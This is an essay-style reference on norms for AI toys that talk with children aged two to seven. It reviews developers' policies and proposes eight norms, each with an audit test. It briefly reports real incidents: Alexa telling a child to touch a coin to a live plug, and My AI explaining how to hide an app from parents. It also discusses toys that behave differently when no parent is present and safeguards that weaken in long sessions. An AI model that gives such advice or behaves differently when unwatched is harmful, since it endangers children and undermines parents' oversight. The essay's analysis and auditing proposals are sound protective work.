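Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what a person wants and that respects other people as well as the user. Both norms suit a four-year-old, whose wants are hard to read and whose requests may affect a sibling. In their account, a good assistant also respects the user's values and leaves hard choices to the user, without deciding which option is best. This suits young children badly, because they have few settled values to respect and a talking toy should not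 be neutral about a child climbing on the cooker.

Manufacturers advertise AI toys as friends. One early-years practitioner told University of Cambridge researchers that the danger was a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". Anthropic has compared its model Claude to a brilliant friend with a doctor's knowledge, but Claude is a product for adults. Common Sense Media found that even with teenagers, Claude did not always identify what role to play when they brought it their most sensitive questions, because good advice depends on context that a trusted adult or a doctor has. A toy has even less context, because a four-year-old can't supply it.

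This reference compares these systems to a librarian who runs a story hour, which is probably the nearest human role. She reads aloud in the characters' voices, asks what the bear will find in the cave, and answers questions about whales. If a child said he was being hurt, she would tell somebody. She is pleased when children leave with a book, but she doesn't follow them home or ask them to love her. A talking toy goes home with the child, which is a reason to allow it less than we allow her.

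A role's standards can be bad, as they were when governesses were expected to use the cane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards. They suggest that developers collecting judgements about harm give priority to the people most exposed to it, or even go by the strongest objection. Four-year-olds can't negotiate, so parents, nursery staff and older children who once had such toys would have to speak for them. Going by the strongest objection would leave a toy with very little to talk about, so this rule would work better for a toy's default settings than for everything it may say.

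### What researchers and developers already ask for

Education researcher Nomisha Kurian bases her guidelines on an "empathy gap", meaning that chatbots imitate sympathy fluently but don't reliably understand the situation they are responding to. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Later, a journalist posing as a teenager told Snapchat's My AI that his parents wanted to delete the app. My AI recommended an honest conversation, then explained how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about.

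Kurian's framework has 28 items, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*. These include whether a system notices that a child is frightened or lonely, whether it can bring in a human, whether it consistently presents itself as a machine, and what justifies using it where a person could do the job. Kurian's *Introducing “Developmentally Aligned Design”* (2025) proposes child development as an ethical guide for AI. OwnYourAI lists the approach's four principles as perceptual fit, cognitive scaffolding, interface simplicity and relational integrity. Şahin, writing for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says a child's chatbot should be able to end a conversation, move it to a suitable subject, and explain why it can't answer.

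These proposals cover the right subjects. But most of the 28 items are questions, and a company can answer "yes, it notices loneliness" without measuring how often the system does.

AI developers' own rules begin with minimum ages. OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek bar children under 13 and Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18, according to Synnistry's *The Most Popular AI Toys Aren’t Made for Kids*. Those limits apply to people who use the companies' products themselves. A toy maker reaches the same models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software call on another's, and there the rules differ:

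- Under OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, developers who serve minors should add safeguards. They may not process the personal data of under-13s without first arranging that OpenAI retains none of it. (The toy maker could still keep its own copy.)
- Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* opened its models to products for minors, such as tutoring, if the makers add safety features and disclose that users are dealing with AI. Anthropic gives age verification as one example of such a feature.
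- Google forbids the use of its Gemini API in products for under-18s, but Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that BubblePal pendants and Miko robots use it anyway.

A four-year-old who may not open an account with any of these companies can therefore own a bear that runs on one of their models. The companies do little to check whether developers are building products for children. Futurism reports that PIRG signed up as a developer with five of them and that only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025 after PIRG published its findings about the toy maker's bear (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025), but the suspension didn't last.

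OpenAI has gone further for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put their safety first, to encourage offline relationships, to treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what to expect. The model should take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep a secret about unsafe behaviour. The company also reminds users to take breaks in long sessions, and gives the under-18 version to anyone whose age it can't determine.

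A separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, followed in August 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). When Common Sense Media tested it, it blocked sexual role-play but rarely alerted parents (송, *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*, 2026). OpenAI disputed the method, saying that a link to a parent's account takes some hours to become active. The company has since put stricter limits on its answers to teenagers about firearms, even when the questions appear harmless (Chen, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, 2026).

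Principles written for 13-year-olds are little help to a company making a toy for five-year-olds, who won't ask about firearms but may ask whether their toy bear gets lonely. More evidence may come from a research network to which OpenAI pledged $2 million in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the researchers will control their conclusions, and negative results will also be published.

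### Eight norms and how to test them

The eight norms below are for systems that talk with children aged about two to seven. "Adapted" means that part of the norm appears in a published source and the extension to young children is original to this reference.

| Norm | Origin | Views that support it | What an auditor would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train on or reward a young child's time or attachment | Adapted from OpenAI | All but preference satisfaction | Inspect training data, product experiments and staff bonuses |
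| Let the child leave at once | Adapted from British guidance and New York law | All four, though preference satisfaction only for short plans | Say goodbye thousands of times, early and late in a session |
| Use no influence that would fail if a carer saw it | This reference's own | Later endorsement, the child's good | Compare replies with and without a parent in the room |
| Join in pretend play without claiming real feelings | Adapted from Kurian | Preference satisfaction, the child's good | Mix pretend offers with sincere questions |
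| Send the child back to people and to unaided play | Adapted from OpenAI and Kurian | Open future, the child's good | Count how often the system hands over a game and then stays quiet |
| Widen interests instead of repeating what held attention | This reference's own | Open future, the child's good | Simulate a month with a child who loves diggers |
| Teach widely shared values and leave contested ones to the family | This reference's own, from the debate over parents' authority | The child's good; the open future in part | State opposite beliefs and compare the replies |
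| Report danger, keep other confidences, and remember little | Adapted from Kurian and New York law | The child's good, the open future | Plant facts and disclosures, and trace where they go |

### Time, attachment and leaving

The rule about training comes first because if a developer never rewards longer conversations, training gives the system no reason to learn to plead for more talk at bedtime. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time that doesn't benefit them. For young children, the promise should rule out optimising for time at all, because the current wording lets the company decide which time is beneficial.

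The norm also covers rewards and pricing tied to how much a child uses the toy. The Miko 3 robot has given children "gems" for turning it on. Common Sense Media found toys marketed as always-available companions that limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's affection for the toy gives the parent a reason to subscribe. An auditor would need to examine the company's records as well as the toy. If the company tested two voices and chose the one that kept children using the toy longer, it broke the norm, even if nobody trained a model on the result.

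A manufacturer could reasonably object that it needs to know whether children use a toy to tell a good product from a broken one. It can count sessions to find faults, as long as nobody earns a bonus for a higher count, and it can learn what children enjoy by watching them play and asking their parents. Toys that happen to hold attention will still do better in the market, so the other norms need their own tests.

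To let the child leave at once, the system should answer "bye" with "bye", without adding a question, a new game or a sad voice. A tired child would find any of these hard to resist. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that even adults' wants change from hour to hour with bodily states such as hunger. The auditor should test this norm by saying goodbye after two minutes and again after two hours, because safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as they did in PIRG's tests.

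A system can encourage a child who is struggling with a puzzle to try once more, but the encouragement should end once the child says he or she wants to stop. Teachers will object that children often quit just before they succeed, and that "try once more" is sometimes the kindest thing to say. Some children will give up puzzles they could have finished. A parent in the room can still insist, and is the right person to do so.

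The norm about carers is the carers' half of the substitute test. To check it, the auditor repeats the same conversation with the toy many times, and in half of the runs the child mentions that Mum is there. Suppose the toy suggests another game after 2% of goodbyes when she is present and 9% when she isn't. With 1,000 goodbyes of each kind, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two percentage points, so this toy has learned to behave differently when Mum is absent. Parents will disagree about which influences they would stop, and some would stop talk of evolution. The auditor should look for influences that most of a varied panel of parents would stop, and leave the rest to each family's settings.

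### Pretending, people and new interests

A rule that separates pretence from sincere claims would work better than a literal reading of Kurian's item about presenting as a machine, which would produce another toy that spoils a bedtime game by announcing that it doesn't sleep. The toy can play a hungry dragon, accept an invisible cake and say it needs salt. If the child stops and asks, "Are you really hungry?", the toy says no, it's a toy, and offers to go on being the dragon. An auditor could mix 200 pretend offers with 200 sincere questions and have nursery teachers judge whether the toy played along with the offers and answered the questions truthfully.

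Three-year-olds don't always recognise where a game ends, so some will believe that a character who pretends to be hungry really is. This does little harm if the pretend feeling stays within the game, but no pretend feeling may influence a real decision. For example, a system playing a dragon may say it is sad that the knight stole its gold, but not that it is sad the child is going to bed, because that could make the child want to stay up.

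Sending children back to people addresses the worry that even a polite toy might take a brother's place. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Beyond the Engagement Trap* similarly proposes that designers aim to support a child's development, not to keep the child attached to the device. In practice, a toy might start a story about a lost penguin, suggest that the child build the penguin a house, and then say nothing until the child speaks to it. This silence is the most important part of the exchange, and its length is easy to measure.

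Telling a girl to "go and ask your family" is useless, and may hurt her, if her father is on a night shift and her brother is fifteen. The toy has no information about who is at home, so it should suggest things she can do alone as often as it mentions people, and drop the suggestion if she ignores it. She may just want company, in which case the toy can keep answering her.

The norm about interests applies to what the system offers, and leaves the child free to ask for anything. If a simulated child asks for diggers every day for a month, the auditor looks only at the system's own suggestions. If half of them are about something other than diggers in the first week, but only one in twenty are by the fourth, the system is narrowing what it offers to whatever held the child's attention. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much variety is ideal, because the test only detects whether variety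 shrinks.

Deep interests are good for children, and some autistic children take particular comfort in theirs. A system that kept steering a boy from trains to ballet would be disrespectful and tiresome. One unforced suggestion of a new interest per conversation is enough, and carers should be able to turn these suggestions off. Suggestions can also build on the existing interest, such as moving from trains to bridges.

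### Values, secrets and memory

A toy that talks with children cannot avoid teaching values, since even praising a child for taking turns teaches one. Nearly every family that might buy the toy supports sharing, honesty and not hitting, so it can teach these. On God, eating meat or whether winning matters, it should explain that people differ and suggest that the child ask their family. An auditor can test for bias by stating opposite beliefs to the toy ("I believe in God", "I don't believe in God") and having raters who see only the toy's replies score the warmth of each one. If the replies to one belief are warmer, the toy is favouring that belief.

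Parents disagree about which questions belong to the family. Some think that whether girls can be builders is one of them, and others think it is settled. A workable division is for the system to state facts plainly (some women build houses, and some children have two mothers) and leave questions about how people ought to live to the family. Because this won't satisfy everyone, the company should publish how it has drawn the line so that parents can choose another product.

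Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from an American children's advocacy group, points out that children confide in toys without fully understanding that the toys record them, and that a toy may also record a visiting friend whose parents never agreed to it. This supports limiting how long toys keep what they hear. A toy needs to remember a character's name until the story ends, and perhaps that the child is allergic to nuts, but not that the child cried two months ago. An auditor can test what a toy retains by telling it fifty things one day and checking which ones it uses the next.

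A system that erases its memory every evening will miss the pattern if a child reveals gradually, over several weeks, that somebody is hurting him. Common Sense Media noticed a related problem in Claude, where teenagers who deleted what Claude remembered about them got less restricted answers. The solution is to keep a separate record of possible signs of danger, which the system can't use in conversation and only trained staff can read.

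Staff need to read each alert and decide whom to tell, because most alerts will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 children talk to a toy each day, ten of them disclose something dangerous, and the software catches 90% of real disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. Each day it will flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. Sending every alert straight to parents would frighten many families needlessly and would occasionally warn a parent who is doing the harm.

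Children might also confide less if they knew the toy could tell an adult. Abbasi and colleagues found in 2022 that children told a small robot more about their mental health than they told a human interviewer, partly because they thought the robot wouldn't get them into trouble. Children might tell more to a toy that promised secrecy, but the toy could help only by breaking its promise. It is more honest for the toy to say from the start, "If something is hurting you, I'll get a grown-up to help."

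### Three conversations

The first takes place at bedtime, when the time a father set for the toy is up and his daughter tells it, "I love you, don't go." A poor answer would be "I love you too! I'll miss you so much. Shall we have one more story?" The toy claims a feeling it doesn't have, gives her a reason to worry about it, and overrides her father. Citing its guidelines, as the toy Gabbo did, would be worse in a different way, because the child has said something loving and would hear the reply as a rebuff. Sherry Turkle, who studied children with sociable robots, observed that the children took even a robot's glitches as signs that it disliked them.

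A better answer would be "What a kind thing to say! I'm a toy, so I won't be lonely tonight. You can hug me while you fall asleep, and Daddy's nearby if you want him. Night night." The truth about the toy's feelings is a relief here because the girl no longer has to look after it. If she asks again, the toy can say goodnight once more and then stay quiet. If she cries, it should call her father.

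In the second conversation, a boy asks, "Is my friend bad because she doesn't believe in God?" A poor answer would be "She just hasn't learned about God yet. Maybe you can teach her!" This encourages him to convert her and assumes that his family believes in God. "No, lots of clever people don't believe in God" favours disbelief. "I can't talk about religion" avoids taking a side, but leaves him thinking that his friend might be bad.

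The toy could say instead, "She can be a kind friend and believe different things from you. People believe lots of different things about God. What does your family think? You could ask them at breakfast." The first sentence isn't neutral, because a few parents believe that unbelief is wicked, and they remain free to tell him so. The toy should still say it, because treating other people decently is among the most widely shared values, and because the answer affects his friend too.

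The third begins when a child asks for the same bear story for the tenth time. "You've heard that one! Let's try something new" is a poor answer because it refuses a harmless wish for the sake of variety. "Great choice! And I've got six more bear stories lined up after it" is also poor, because it turns the wish into an hour of listening. Repetition is also useful. Jessica Horst and colleagues found in 2011 that three-year-olds learned more new words from hearing one story several times than from hearing the same words in several stories.

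A better answer would be "The bear story! Do you want to tell me the bit in the cave this time?" The child hears the story and tells part of it. When the story ends, the toy can say, "The end. I wonder what the bear does tomorrow. You could draw it," and stop. If the child wants an eleventh reading, the toy reads the story again, unless a parent has said it's time for bed.

### When the norms pull in different directions

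Warmth and avoiding attachment are the hardest norms to reconcile. Cold replies would protect children from attachment, but they would make a miserable toy and might teach children that affection is embarrassing. A designer can instead be generous with warmth about the child and forbid warmth about the toy's supposed needs. "You built that all by yourself!" would be just as true if the child never spoke to the toy again, whereas "I'm so happy when you're here" gives the child a reason to stay. Some children will grow attached anyway, as they do to blankets, and that isn't a fault in the design.

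For other conflicts, an order of priority helps. Anthropic similarly ranks Claude's priorities, with ethical conduct above the company's specific guidelines and those guidelines above helpfulness. For a young child's toy, protection from serious harm should come first, followed by the child's freedom to leave and honest answers to sincere questions, then the family's instructions, and finally enjoyment and learning. If a boy says that his uncle hurts him and then says "bye", the toy lets him go and alerts the staff, which respects both his freedom to leave and his need for protection. If a mother instructs the toy to say that it will cry unless her daughter eats her peas, the toy refuses, because honesty outranks the instruction. If she asks it never to mention dragons, it obeys even though her daughter loves them, because the family's instructions outrank enjoyment.

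A system shouldn't apply this order mechanically. A grazed knee is a harm, but it doesn't justify an alert, and a system that treated every small risk as an emergency would prevent ordinary pretend play. Where two norms seem equally important, the designer should prefer the mistake that is easier to put right. For example, nobody can take back a confidence once a toy has repeated it, but a child who misses a story tonight can hear it tomorrow.

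### Adults under heavy influence

Some adults also find it hard to resist a system that talks with them, for example because they are lonely and use a companion app for hours a day. They can't inspect a company's training data any more than a child can, so the rule against training on time or attachment applies to adults almost as strongly. The rule about leaving does too. An adult may reasonably want a tutor that argues when she tries to give up, but she should be the one who turns that on.

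The norm about carers also applies to adults, with the adult user taking the carer's place. An influence should still work if the user knew how it worked and what the company gained from it. The rule about feelings needs more change. Many adults enjoy a character who says "I missed you" and know that it is fiction, so forbidding this would treat them like young children. The system should still answer their sincere questions truthfully.

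The remaining norms would mostly be paternalistic if applied to adults. An adult may prefer to be alone, read only crime novels, and want an AI that will argue with her about God. She can decide how much the AI remembers, provided she can see and delete the record. The AI would betray her by telling her sister what she said in confidence, except perhaps when someone's life is in danger.

An adult, unlike a young child, can also commit in advance to a limit on her own behaviour. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often plan to wait for something better and then change their minds as the moment of choice approaches. Suppose a woman asks her companion app on Sunday to stop chatting at eleven every night, but at eleven on Monday she wants to continue. Stopping isn't paternalistic, because she set the rule. She should be able to cancel it, but the app could make the change take effect the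 next day, when she is less tired.

An adult with dementia may lose these abilities one at a time, and some of the norms for children then become appropriate again, such as warning a carer about danger. But unlike a four-year-old, the adult has a history that a system can follow. If a man said the same prayers every night for sixty years, the system can respect that settled value by playing them to him, even if he can no longer explain why he wants them.
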